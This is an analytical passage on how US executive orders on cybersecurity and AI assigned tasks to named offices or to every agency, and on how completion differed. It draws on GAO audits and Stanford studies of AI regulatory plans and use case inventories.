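Executive Order 14028, on cybersecurity, offers a closer parallel because it gave some tasks to named offices and others to every agency. President Biden signed it in May 2021, after hackers had entered federal networks through SolarWinds software. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), GAO found 115 provisions in the order and picked out 55 requirements to lead or oversee the government's work. OMB, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, were responsible for these. By March 2024, the three had fully completed 49 and partly completed five. The last did not apply, so they had fully completed 49 of 54, or 91%.

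That rate is high, but it may include actions completed late. Every action with a specified date was due by May 2022, and GAO counted almost two years later.

An earlier audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), covers the parallel tasks. It shows how much progress 23 large civilian agencies had made by August 2023 in carrying out the same order and the related OMB and CISA instructions.

| Task | Who had to do it | Done |
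|---|---|---|
| Leadership tasks, such as writing guidance and procedures | CISA, NIST and OMB | 49 of 54 tasks |
| Sign an agreement to share security data with CISA | Each agency | 23 of 23 agencies |
| Install software that detects intrusions on at least 80% of devices | Each agency | 16 of 23 agencies |
| Reach the advanced level of event logging | Each agency | 3 of 23 agencies |

The tasks in the first and last rows are too different for the roughly sevenfold gap between them to show how much more reliable named offices are. The named offices mostly had to write or review something. Event logging means recording activity across an agency's systems and keeping the records for investigators, which can take more storage, new equipment and people who know how to run it. Seventeen agencies were still at the lowest level of event logging, which GAO calls "not effective". Every agency completed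 the parallel task of signing an agreement. Rates for parallel tasks ranged from 13% to 100%, too wide a range for the form of the assignment to explain.

Money may explain part of it. CISA set aside $257 million from a 2021 law to help agencies with intrusion detection software and a program that monitors their networks. For logging, the order gave tasks to "each agency" and told one named office, OMB, to work with agencies on the resources they needed. OMB could not show GAO that it had done so, and agencies told the auditors that staff shortages and technical difficulties were holding them back.

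Of the five partly completed tasks, two belonged to the Department of Homeland Security and three to OMB. The department had finished one of its tasks, a list of critical software, by November 2024. OMB's three tasks all concerned costs or resources. OMB staff told the auditors that they regularly discussed costs with each agency, but they could not produce an analysis. As of November 2024, GAO still listed all three of its recommendations to OMB as open.

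Unclear instructions also held agencies back when they knew the instructions applied to them. CISA wrote a playbook for responding to attacks, and all 23 agencies substantially completed its preparation steps. None completed every step, and GAO found that this was partly because the playbook lacked enough detail on some of them. For example, it called for "regular" recovery exercises without specifying how often. Officials at eight agencies pointed to an exercise led by the Department of Homeland Security, while officials at other agencies said their agencies did not require a full test.

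In March 2022 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, took over tracking the order's requirements to completion. The 91% for the leadership tasks therefore reflects both named offices and White House tracking. GAO did not measure how the offices would have done without that tracking.

### Which comparisons isolate the assignment

None of these studies changes only who receives a task. In each, something else changes too, or the recipient does not change at all.

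| Study | Main comparison | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Montjoy and O'Toole | Clear or vague, funded or unfunded | All 24 problems arose inside a single agency |
| Kennedy | Agency named or not | Orders tend to name the agencies they concern |
| Kennedy and Rudalevige | More or less specific orders | Specific orders may define both the recipient and the product |
| Gersen and O'Connell | Deadline or no deadline | Deadlines fall on important rules and on few agencies |
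| Kalev and colleagues | Responsible person or other programs | Employers chose their own programs |
| GAO's two cybersecurity audits | Three named offices or each agency | Type of task, money and oversight all differ |

Kennedy's study best isolates the effect of naming agencies, though even there the relevance of the order could account for much of the difference. Kalev and colleagues do the same for naming a responsible person within an organization, but their evidence comes from firms. The deadline research does not cover naming, though it suggests that a date alone would give a named office only a modest lead. The evidence for specifying a clear product is stronger because it recurs in GAO's old reports, Kennedy's orders and the cybersecurity playbook. A fair test of naming would therefore compare tasks with the same product, deadline, funding and overseer that differ only in whether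 one office or a class of agencies must deliver the product.

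## Agency AI plans under the 2019 order: covered agencies were never told

Executive Order 13859 required the head of every "implementing agency" with regulatory authorities to review those authorities and send OMB a plan for regulating AI in line with OMB's guidance. Parallel tasks like this one are the most likely to stall when agencies are unsure whether they are covered, and the White House never told these agencies that they were.

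### From the order to the missing plans

Agencies could not start their plans until OMB issued its guidance. President Trump signed the order on February 11, 2019, giving the OMB Director until August 10 to issue it. OMB published a draft in January 2020, took comments until March, and issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020. That was about 15 months late, though *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) puts the delay at 16 months. Agencies then had 180 days to produce their plans, which were due on May 17, 2021. They would have been due in February 2020 if OMB had met its deadline.

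M-21-06 required agencies to fill in a detailed template covering the laws that let them regulate AI, the information on AI that they collected from companies, the most important uses of AI within their authority, the rules that hindered AI, and any regulation they were planning. Agencies had to email the completed template to OMB and post it on their websites. But OMB addressed the memorandum to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, and did not list which ones had to submit a plan.

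The order defined implementing agencies as those that do basic AI research, develop and use AI, give educational grants, and regulate AI, as determined by the co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI. Because the list used "and," an agency that did only some of these things could not tell from the text whether it qualified.

Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford looked for a public list of implementing agencies and found none. They asked a member of the Select Committee and got no answer. So they drew up their own list of 41 agencies, covering the cabinet-level departments and agencies, the 19 independent regulatory agencies, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). For each agency, they checked the web page where OMB wanted the plan posted, then searched Google, the agency's own site and the government's AI website. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, they had found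 plans from only five agencies (12%): the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, and USAID.

The 12% rate (5 of 41 agencies) is probably too low as a measure of compliance. The team acknowledged that its list might include agencies that did not have to produce a plan, and the list does include OMB and OSTP themselves. None of the 19 independent regulators had posted a plan, and excluding them raises the rate to 5 of 22, or 23%. The search would also have missed any agency that emailed its plan to OMB but never posted it.

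### Fourteen designations that nobody announced

OSTP told GAO's auditors that it had designated 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies as implementing agencies. They were twelve departments (Agriculture, Commerce, Education, Energy, Health, Homeland Security, Interior, Justice, State, Transportation, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) plus NASA and the National Science Foundation. In June 2023, OSTP officials said that any agency with a representative on the Select Committee was an implementing agency and should have known it. They also said that OSTP had not notified each agency, and that if anyone else had, there was no record of it.

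Of eight agencies that GAO discusses, two could not say whether OSTP had designated them as implementing agencies. Another said it was "likely" one, and another said it "appears to be" one, although neither OSTP nor OMB had told it so.

OSTP argued that the implementing agencies were simply the members of the Select Committee, and that it had told those agencies they were members. GAO rejected this argument because the order defines implementing agencies by what they do, without mentioning membership, and leaves the decision to the co-chairs. OSTP also pointed out that the order does not require anyone to communicate the designations. GAO agreed, but replied that agencies cannot be expected to know about a decision if nobody tells them.

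OSTP's second point is correct and identifies a flaw in the order. The drafters named the officials who would decide which agencies were covered, but they set no deadline and did not require those officials to publish anything. Naming an office did not help because OSTP could make the decision, keep it to itself and still comply with the order.

In December 2023, GAO recommended that OSTP send out a list of the agencies that had to follow M-21-06. OSTP disagreed. The recommendation was one of eight in GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter on the advice it most wanted OSTP to take. FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* reported that OSTP was still relying on the wording of the 2019 order. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) dropped the recommendation, though GAO still wanted OSTP to carry it out. *Priority Open Recommendations*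 (2026) highlights two areas, research security and progress toward national science goals. In April 2026, GAO's web page for the audit still listed the recommendation as open, with no news from OSTP since July 2024.

OSTP had carried out every recommendation GAO made to it in fiscal year 2020, compared with about 70% across the government, so the refusal was unusual. Lack of staff is an unlikely reason for it, since a list of 14 names would have taken very little work.

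### A check on OSTP's defense

If OSTP was right that committee members already knew they were covered, the designated agencies should have posted plans more often than the others. Combining the Stanford list with OSTP's designations can test this. Eighteen of the 23 large civilian agencies appear in the Stanford study.

| OSTP's decision | Agencies in the Stanford study | Posted a plan by November 2022 | Share |
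|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | 12 | 3 (Energy, Health, Veterans Affairs) | 25% |
| Not designated | 6 | 2 (Environmental Protection Agency, USAID) | 33% |

The designations made no visible difference to which agencies produced plans. Three of the five plans came from designated agencies, and we would expect 3.3 if the plans had come from the 18 agencies at random.

The samples are too small to rule out a real effect. If designated agencies were truly twice as likely to post a plan, at 40% against 20%, the other agencies would still match or beat the designated agencies' rate about 23% of the time in samples of this size. The check also cannot show what a published list would have achieved, since no agency saw one. It is evidence against the claim that a seat on the committee gave agencies enough notice. Perhaps the committee's representatives knew their agencies were covered, but the lawyers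 and regulators who would have written the plans did not.

### What the five plans contained

The five plans that Lawrence and colleagues found were very uneven.

| Agency | Laws that let it regulate AI | Planned regulation | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 11 | 4 actions | 32 collections of information, 12 priority uses of AI, 10 barriers |
| Veterans Affairs | None | None | 14 priority uses, 3 barriers |
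| Environmental Protection Agency | None | None | A handful of AI uses that might serve its goals |
| USAID | None | None | Nothing further |
| Energy | None | None | "None" in every part of the template |

Health was the only agency to identify power to regulate AI. Two of the 11 statutes it listed do not mention AI, but the department included them because they might give it indirect authority over health data and technology. Seven of its 12 priority uses were private products that it regulates, such as software for treating wrist fractures. Veterans Affairs listed uses such as identifying patients at risk of suicide and sorting incoming medical evidence. These look like tools for its own work, but M-21-06 did not cover the government's own use of AI.

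Energy's plan is harder to judge. GAO lists Energy among the agencies that reported no authority over AI, yet grades its plan as fully implemented. A department without that authority can truthfully write "None" five times, and readers learn more from that than from no response. Energy's plan was filed and may have been complete, but it is hard to see how it could have been effective.

It also shows that an agency that knew it was covered and had no power over AI could have finished the template in minutes, once its lawyers had confirmed this. A shortage of staff is therefore a weak explanation for why agencies with nothing to report did not respond. They more likely did not know about the task, thought it did not apply to them, or expected nobody to ask.

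### Agencies that decided for themselves

The task applied only to implementing agencies that had regulatory authorities, and the agencies judged for themselves whether they had them. When GAO asked, 16 of the 22 agencies it assessed said they had no regulatory authority over uses of AI. The 16 included Commerce, Treasury, and Housing and Urban Development. Lawrence and colleagues had singled out Commerce and Housing and Urban Development, along with Transportation and Homeland Security, as agencies whose missing plans were notable because of what they regulate.

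Six agencies told GAO that they had such authority, and OSTP had designated all six. Two of them, Health and Justice, had written plans by September 2023, while Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation had not. That rate of 33% is nearly three times the Stanford figure. GAO's count leaves out any agency that decides the task does not apply to it, whereas the Stanford study counts that agency as a failure. Without an official list, neither method can give the true rate.

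The reasons the four agencies gave count against the view that unclear coverage caused the whole problem, because no agency said it was unaware that the task applied to it. Agriculture said that its AI work was mostly internal research, which was irrelevant because the plan concerned AI that the department might regulate. Homeland Security said it had set up a working group with no end date. Interior cited a lack of resources, and Transportation said its plan was still in interagency review.

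GAO's audit then removed any doubt that these four departments were covered. In December 2023 it recommended by name that each department's secretary submit a plan, and all four departments agreed. Transportation sent its plan to OMB in April 2024, almost three years after the original deadline. The other three promised plans by December 2024, but in April 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, with notes that had not changed since mid-2024. Clear coverage and an auditor's attention therefore produced one plan out of four. By then the task was old and the White House had moved on to newer orders, so a clear list in 2019 might have worked better.

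### A named office in the same order

The order also required NIST to write a plan, which NIST delivered on August 9, 2019, one day before the 180-day deadline. To prepare it, NIST requested information from the public through the Federal Register, held a workshop with more than 400 people from government and industry, talked to members of the Select Committee, and took comments on a draft. GAO found that the plan covered every element the order required. The plan identified nine areas in which AI needed standards, including safety and performance testing, and made four recommendations to the government.

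OMB also had a named task and a 180-day deadline, but it took more than three times that long. So naming an office and setting a deadline cannot by themselves explain why NIST finished on time. NIST was doing its usual work, and its plan made recommendations that no agency was bound to follow. It had to consult many people but did not need their approval. OMB was writing instructions for regulators, in coordination with three other White House officials.

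Other tasks in the order fall between these two.

| Task in the 2019 order | Who had to do it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan on technical standards | NIST | One day early |
| Notice asking the public how to improve access to federal data | OMB | About two months late |
| Report on cloud computing for AI research | Select Committee on AI | More than a year late |
| Memorandum on regulating AI | OMB | About 15 months late |
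| Plans for regulating AI | Agencies that nobody had listed | 36 of 41 not posted after 18 months |

Every product in the table that the order assigned to an identified body eventually appeared, while most of the agencies' plans did not. This comparison favors the named bodies, because the table includes only results that Lawrence and colleagues could confirm. Of the order's 11 requirements with deadlines, they confirmed that five were implemented, could not tell what happened to another five, and marked only the agencies' plans as not implemented. Some of the unknown cases may be failures by named offices that left no public record.

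A missing NIST plan would also have been obvious, and one office would have been to blame. The Department of the Interior's missing plan was one of several dozen, and nobody outside the government could be sure that Interior owed one.

### Low priority and a new president

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame weak capacity. They argue that agencies lacked technical experts and committed leaders, and that the vague orders made this worse by leaving each agency to work out what applied to it. They add that agencies with many duties may neglect those that nobody enforces or that seem remote from their main work. Health's plan fits this account, and they link its depth to the department's wider work on AI. In 2021, the year the plans were due, Health published an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI, and Health's Food and Drug Administration published an action plan for AI in medical devices.

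Low priority explains the Department of Transportation's delay less well. The department oversees the safety of aircraft and cars, so regulating AI is close to its main work, yet its plan took until 2024. Low priority is also hard to separate from unclear coverage, because an agency that does not want a task has a reason to read an ambiguous order as not applying to it. A published list of covered agencies would have ruled out that reading, even if it did not raise the task's priority.

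The change of president is a more specific rival explanation. OMB issued M-21-06 two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, and the plans came due four months into President Biden's term. Officials may put less effort into a policy that they expect the next administration to drop, and Lawrence and colleagues say that they cannot rule this out. Much of the memorandum was about not holding back AI with needless regulation, which the new White House may have cared about less. But the plans came due under Biden only because OMB was late. On the original schedule, agencies would have owed them almost a year before Trump left office.

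The transition cannot be the whole explanation either. A month after losing the election, Trump signed the order that created AI use case inventories, and 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies went on to prepare one. Biden's officials sent out a template for the inventories in 2021, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The regulatory plans seem to have had no such support after the election.

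The change of president is a better explanation for the agencies' inaction than for OSTP's silence. OSTP did not announce the designations in the almost two years it had under Trump before Biden took office, and it refused to announce them under Biden. Trump returned in January 2025 and appointed Michael Kratsios to run OSTP. Kratsios had argued for a national AI strategy in *Wired* the month Trump signed the original order, but the recommendation to publish a list stayed open.

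## AI use case inventories under the 2020 order

The 2020 order assigned the AI use case inventory to "each agency" and took most of its exceptions from the US Code, so no committee had to decide which agencies were covered. In November 2022, 77% of the largest agencies had posted an inventory and none of the smaller ones had. Every covered agency got the same instruction, template and deadline, so the wording of the assignment cannot explain that gap.

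### From a template to a plan for every system

Agencies could not begin their inventories until the Chief Information Officers Council published the format. The order gave the council 60 days, until the start of February 2021, but the council issued its guidance that October, about eight months late. As a result, the inventories were due on March 22, 2022, instead of in the summer of 2021.

According to GAO, the council asked for each use's name, the agency and office behind it, a contact person, a summary of what the AI does, its stage of development, and whether the agency should withhold it from the public list. Agencies had to include both current and planned uses. They could leave out classified and sensitive uses, research and development, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

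After finishing its inventory, an agency had 60 days to share it with other agencies, so that those with similar uses could coordinate, and 120 days to publish it. Within the same 120 days, it also had to produce a plan to fix or retire systems that broke the order's nine principles. Under these principles, AI should be, for example, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored.

GAO's 2023 audit shows how far the large civilian agencies had come by that September.

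| Step | Who had to act | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the format | Chief Information Officers Council | February 2021 | Done in October 2021 |
| Compile the inventory | Each agency | March 2022 | 20 of 20 agencies |
| Share it with other agencies | Each agency | 60 days after compiling it | No separate grade |
| Publish it | Each agency | 120 days after compiling it | 18 of 18 agencies |
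| Plan to fix or retire systems | Each agency | 120 days after compiling it | 10 of 20 agencies, and 2 more in part |

These fractions leave out agencies that said a step did not apply to them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no AI uses. The National Science Foundation and USAID reported none that they should make public. GAO accepted these answers, mistakenly in the SBA's case.

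### How the count changes with the list of agencies

Lawrence and colleagues had found a much lower rate ten months earlier. They started with a federal directory of 278 agencies and sub-agencies and removed those that the order exempts and a few that no longer existed, which left 220. From late October to mid-November 2022, they searched for each one's inventory the same way they had searched for the regulatory plans.

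They then repeated the count for narrower groups. A "parent" agency here is a department or free-standing agency taken together with everything inside it.

| Agencies counted | Number | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Parent agencies | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| Parent agencies with more than 400 employees | 37 | 21 | 57% |
| Large parent agencies with known AI uses | 23 | 11 | 48% |
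| CFO Act agencies that the order covers | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The figure for all 220 overstates the failure. The Department of Justice posted an inventory that listed uses at only two of the 14 sub-agencies in the study, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The other 12 therefore count as having no inventory, although some may have had no AI to list.

To find agencies that certainly had AI uses to list, the team used *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, who had searched for machine learning at 142 federal agencies in 2019 and found it at 64. The 23 large parent agencies in the table come from that report. The article's text implies that 12 of them lacked an inventory, but its list of agencies shows 11. HUD, one of the 11, had stated publicly that it had no relevant AI uses, but the 2019 search contradicted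 this. The bottom row of the table gives HUD credit for that statement.

Every CFO Act agency is also a parent agency, so the 17 parent agencies with an inventory must be the same as the 17 CFO Act agencies with one. So none of the 56 parent agencies outside the CFO Act had posted an inventory. Most of them are small and may not have used AI, but six had known uses: the National Archives, the Postal Service, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the International Trade Commission, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Legal Services Corporation. None of these six had an inventory, while 12 of the 17 CFO Act agencies with known uses did. If the 12 inventories had been distributed at random among these 23 agencies, the chance of all six lacking one would have been less than 1%.

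Three of the six may have had an excuse, but it is harder to find one for the rest. Lawrence and colleagues were unsure whether the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission had active uses that belonged in an inventory. Congress set up the Legal Services Corporation as a private nonprofit, so its lawyers might have doubted that it was an agency.

OMB's oversight is one plausible reason for the gap, since the CFO Act gave OMB more authority over the agencies the act covers. Those agencies also tend to have more staff, and all of them belong to the council that wrote the guidance. Council membership alone does not explain the gap, because the National Archives is also a member. We cannot separate the effects of oversight and staffing with these data, but either one explains the gap better than the wording does.

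### Agencies that posted after the study

Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022. By the following July, they knew of several agencies that had since posted an inventory or an explanation, and they named eight: five departments (Education, HUD, Interior, Transportation and the Treasury), OPM, the SBA and the General Services Administration (GSA). All eight are CFO Act agencies, and the researchers knew of only one late poster that was not a CFO Act agency.

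Three of the eight, HUD, Interior and Transportation, had already been counted as having posted, so they may have revised their earlier postings. The other five appear to be the CFO Act agencies that had been missing, so every CFO Act agency under the order had posted something within about seven months.

Agencies that posted inventories in early 2023 may have been embarrassed by the study, but they could also have been responding to Congress, which wrote the inventory into law the same month the study appeared, or to GAO, which had been auditing the same agencies since April 2022. All three pressures reached large agencies more than small ones, since GAO audited only CFO Act agencies and journalists are more likely to ask about the Treasury than about the Railroad Retirement Board.

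### Twenty inventories, five of them complete

The 20 inventories that GAO examined listed 1,241 uses. NASA had the most, with 390, followed by Commerce with 285. Agencies had released 888 of the uses and had marked the other 353 as not for release or left the question blank. Of the 1,241 uses, about 200 were in operation, almost half were planned, and 346 had no stated stage.

Five agencies gave comprehensive information on every use they listed: Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, OPM and the Social Security Administration. Education and OPM were among the agencies that posted their inventories late, so late inventories were not necessarily worse.

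| Problem in the other 15 inventories | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Required entries left blank | 13 |
| Stage of development not among the permitted choices | 9 |
| Research and development projects that did not belong | 9 |
| The same use listed twice | 4 |
| Uses that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 |

The blank fields included the office responsible for a use and the person to contact about it, both of which bear directly on accountability. By September 2023 every agency had at least one responsible AI official, but a reader looking for who ran a particular system might find nobody listed. The inventory was supposed to connect each system to an office, but in these cases it identified only a department with tens of thousands of employees.

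Agencies gave GAO ordinary explanations. USAID said its staff had included research projects by mistake. The State Department had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use later, and it removed 15 other entries after deciding they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development because none of the template's choices fit and there was no "other" option. Some agencies had interpreted the council's instructions differently than GAO did.

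None of these explanations involves confusion about who had to do the work. Several concern the template, which one named body had written and could have tested on a few agencies first. Better instructions would probably have removed the disputes over stages and research projects, but would not have fixed the missing contact names, which the template already requested.

### A facial recognition system that was not on the list

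GAO's completeness grade covers only the uses an agency listed, so an agency could leave out its most important system and still receive the top grade.

Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Traveler Verification Service, which matches images of people's faces as they enter and leave the country. By 2022 the agency had published six privacy assessments of its face and fingerprint operations at the border and built a public website about the technology, and it said it aimed to be "aggressively transparent." But when Lawrence and colleagues checked Homeland Security's public inventory, it listed some of the agency's other AI uses and omitted the Traveler Verification Service.

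In their count, both Homeland Security and Customs and Border Protection had an inventory. A traveler who read that inventory would have learned about minor uses of AI at the border but nothing about the system examining their face. The omission also matters because agencies were supposed to review systems against the order's principles as part of the inventory, so a system missing from the list can more easily escape review. Homeland Security may have included the service in the fuller list it sent to OMB, which would have preserved the review without making it visible to the public. In any case, the department had not written its plan to fix or retire systems when GAO checked.

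Two other omissions had different causes. The Internal Revenue Service uses machine learning to look for fraud in tax refund claims, but the system was not in any inventory because its parent department, the Treasury, had not posted one. The Social Security Administration had posted an inventory of only five uses, which did not include its anti-fraud software, though the agency had apparently not fully deployed it. GAO later counted the agency's inventory among the five comprehensive ones.

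The entries that agencies did publish varied widely in usefulness. US Citizenship and Immigration Services reported that a model for spotting poor fingerprints could catch 98% of the submissions that would be rejected, which might have saved 42,763 repeat appointments in 2020, but would force staff to retake prints in 11% of visits. Readers can use these figures to judge whether the model is worth using. In its entry for a system that ranks tips from the public, the Federal Bureau of Investigation said that it could test and audit the system but gave no results. The order did not appear to require such results, so both entries complied.

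### Silence, sub-agencies and the meaning of "AI"

Lawrence and colleagues traced the inconsistencies to three questions that the order and the council's guidance left open.

Neither text said whether an agency with no AI uses had to file anything. HUD, the National Science Foundation and NIST posted statements that they had nothing to report, while dozens of other agencies posted nothing. A visitor to an agency's website cannot tell whether a missing inventory means that the agency has no AI or that it did not prepare an inventory. Even a statement that there are no uses can mislead. The National Science Foundation's public page reported no qualifying uses, but the foundation told GAO that it did have AI uses, all of them internal.

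Another open question is how a department should report for the offices inside it. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from only three places: 34 at Idaho National Laboratory, 10 at its Office of Electricity and one at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its fossil energy office listed none, though in 2020 it had advertised more than 60 AI projects. Each of the three places that reported listed one person as the contact for all its uses. Lawrence and colleagues thought it plausible that these three had given someone the job of reporting and that the others had not.

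If they were right, this is evidence for naming a responsible person well below the agency level. Another possibility is that the fossil energy projects were research and so exempt. The same pattern appeared at the Department of the Interior, though, where the US Geological Survey supplied 55 of 65 uses. Some of those were joint projects with the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which reported nothing themselves.

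Agencies also had to decide what counted as AI. The order borrowed a definition from a 2018 defense law that covers any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets", along with techniques that approximate a cognitive task. It then exempted research and common commercial products without clearly defining either. Commerce's weather and ocean agency listed 36 uses, mostly scientific, out of the department's total of 49. Other agencies with similar work might reasonably have called it research and listed none of it. GAO counted 277 research projects across nine inventories, more than a fifth of all the uses reported.

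Only the first two questions concern who must act. A directive could settle both in a sentence or two, by requiring every agency to file, even if it has nothing to report, and every department to list the offices it asked. The definition of AI would remain a problem even if the order had named each responsible official.

### Why half the plans were missing

The order also called for plans to fix or retire systems, to be sent to the same recipients as the inventories, but only half of the 20 agencies wrote one. Eight had no plan and two had partial versions. The Environmental Protection Agency had an informal, unapproved document, and NASA's plan did not include steps for dealing with systems that broke the principles.

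Commerce and Interior told GAO that they needed no plans because they had found all their AI uses consistent with the order. More than a year after the plans were due in August 2022, Education, Treasury, Health and Human Services, and OPM said they had started planning or intended to. Homeland Security had issued a policy statement on AI in August 2023 but had no plan. GSA was waiting for a new executive order and memorandum.

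GSA's answer is reasonable for an official who expects the rules to change, and President Biden did sign a new order that October. The answer from Commerce and Interior is harder to judge. If every system met the principles, the departments could have documented this with little work, which would have given an overseer something to check. Without a written finding, nobody outside the departments can tell whether they reviewed their systems.

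Oversight may explain why the inventories did so much better than the plans. Agencies sent their inventories to OMB on a standard spreadsheet and posted them where researchers could count them. The plans went to the agency's own responsible official for approval, and the order did not require agencies to publish them. Writing a plan is also harder than making a list, so the difference between 20 and 10 could reflect the work involved as much as the oversight. GAO's grades do not measure how many systems agencies fixed or retired, which was the purpose of the plans.

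### The inventories since the audit

GAO's recommendations fall into four groups, and its status list for April 2026 shows very different results for each. Four recommendations were closed in total, the same four GAO had counted in July 2025.

| What GAO recommended | Number | Closed by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate inventories | 15 | 0 |
| Plans to fix or retire AI systems | 10 | 0 |
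| Plans for regulating AI | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide tasks of OMB, OSTP and OPM | 6 | 3 |

The named offices had closed three of their six recommendations, while the agencies had closed one of 29. This gap is weaker support for naming an office than it appears, because the three closures came from only two documents. OPM closed two with one memorandum in February 2024. For the third, OMB was supposed to publish a schedule of its planned AI guidance, and GAO accepted Biden's 2023 order as that schedule. OMB had disagreed with the recommendation, and Trump has since revoked the order.

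An open recommendation is also weak evidence that an inventory is still flawed. Most of GAO's notes date from 2024. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had submitted their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that information was still missing. Transportation had followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its list but did not provide a copy. Health and Labor had sent no update. The notes do not cover the 2024 and 2025 inventories that agencies have since filed, so we do not know whether those are more complete.

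The inventories have grown much longer. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, up 70% from roughly 2,100 in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* (2026). The Chief Information Officers Council says that use had already more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Some of this growth must be real, but some may come from more thorough reporting, as OMB now tells agencies to include pilots and anything they retired within the past year. The total also doesn't show how many agencies filed, which is the number needed to test compliance.

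The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to maintain these inventories only through 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, but OMB can change it at any time.

### An agency that asked only one office

The SBA knew the inventory requirement applied to it but failed to meet it for years. It posted its first inventory on March 12, 2026, almost four years after the original deadline and about six weeks after the deadline for that year's list. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026) describes the causes of the delay.

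In 2021 the SBA adopted a machine learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs, but from 2021 through 2023 its officials believed it had no AI uses to report. They told GAO that they had not asked about AI outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer. In its 2023 audit, GAO therefore treated the SBA as exempt from the inventory and counted it, along with HUD, among only ten agencies that met every requirement that applied to them. An agency that had looked harder but listed its uses carelessly would have been rated lower.

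The fraud tool was already public knowledge. In 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, Senator Joni Ernst asked the SBA in a letter why it had not reported AI uses that it had publicly acknowledged. That year the SBA set up a central form to collect AI uses from across the agency, and its internal list grew from zero to 21. Some of the 21 may have been new, but the increase suggests that the SBA had earlier reported none mostly because of whom officials had asked.

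The SBA then failed to publish the list, though it had promised on its website to post an inventory by December 2024. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the SBA had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff who handled the inventory had left. FedScoop reported that the SBA also changed chief information officers several times in early 2025. In March 2025 the agency paused all its AI uses for review, so the inventory it published a year later contained seven early projects with no users outside the development teams.

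The SBA case partly weakens the argument for naming a responsible official. The agency had two responsible AI officials in 2023, one of them the deputy chief information officer, but it did not look for AI uses outside their part of the agency or leave a record that their successors could use. It had no written procedures for who would collect the uses, who would publish them and by when. In February 2026, its officials were still working out how to fill those roles.

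GAO recommended that the chief information officer write such procedures, and the SBA agreed. SBA (2026) now lists the Office of the Chief Information Officer as the owner of the inventory. A U.S. House bill would turn the recommendation into law and give the SBA 45 days to submit a plan for carrying it out. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

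## The 2023 order and the 2025 AI Action Plan: named leads with and without deadlines

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, usually gave a named official a set number of days to act. For example, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to propose rules on foreign customers of US cloud computing companies, and the Secretary of the Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. The order mostly used "relevant agencies" to mean agencies that would help a named lead.

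Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracked Biden's 2023 order line by line. Its *By the Numbers* (2023) divides the order into 150 requirements, while GAO counts more than 100, many with deadlines of between 30 and 540 days. In the tracker's first progress review, *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), Lawrence, Ho and their colleagues concluded that the order defined tasks, responsibilities and timelines much more clearly than the 2019 and 2020 orders, which Lawrence and Ho had also studied.

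### Thirteen tasks out of thirteen

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) examined 13 of the order's tasks and found that the responsible offices had fully implemented all of them by June 2024.

| Who held the task | What they had to do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Convene a task force on hiring AI experts | December 2023 |
| White House staff | Establish the White House AI Council | No date |
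| OMB | Convene a council of agencies' chief AI officers | December 2023 |
| OMB | Issue guidance on how agencies use AI | March 2024 |
| OMB | Issue instructions for AI use case inventories | No date |
| OSTP and OMB | Identify priorities for AI hiring | December 2023 |
| GSA | Have a technology funding board consider giving priority to AI projects | November 2023 |
| GSA | Issue a framework for giving AI products priority in security reviews of cloud services | January 2024 |
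| OPM | Review the need for more flexible hiring | December 2023 |
| OPM | Consider authorizing special appointments | December 2023 |
| OPM | Coordinate one hiring round for several agencies | January 2024 |
| OPM | Issue guidance on pay for AI staff | February 2024 |
| OMB, OPM and GSA, through their technology hiring programs | Plan how to recruit AI experts quickly | December 2023 |

GAO chose tasks that were due by the end of March 2024, affected management or staffing across the government, and had "clear deliverables". The last condition excluded tasks like the order to "prioritize" cyber defense, which has no deliverable for an auditor to check. The perfect score is therefore evidence about well-defined tasks, not about how named offices handle vague ones. Thirteen tasks is also a small sample. Even if GAO had picked them at random, offices that finish only 80% of their work would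 get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05).

Every office on the list either belongs to the White House or normally writes rules for other agencies. None of the 13 tasks required a department like Agriculture to change how it runs its programs.

Some of the tasks were also hard to fail. Biden created the White House AI Council by signing the order. The funding board only had to "consider" AI projects, and GSA officials told GAO that its members had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. GAO gave OMB credit for the inventory instructions based on a set OMB had issued in early 2023, months before the order, and a draft update it had not yet finalized.

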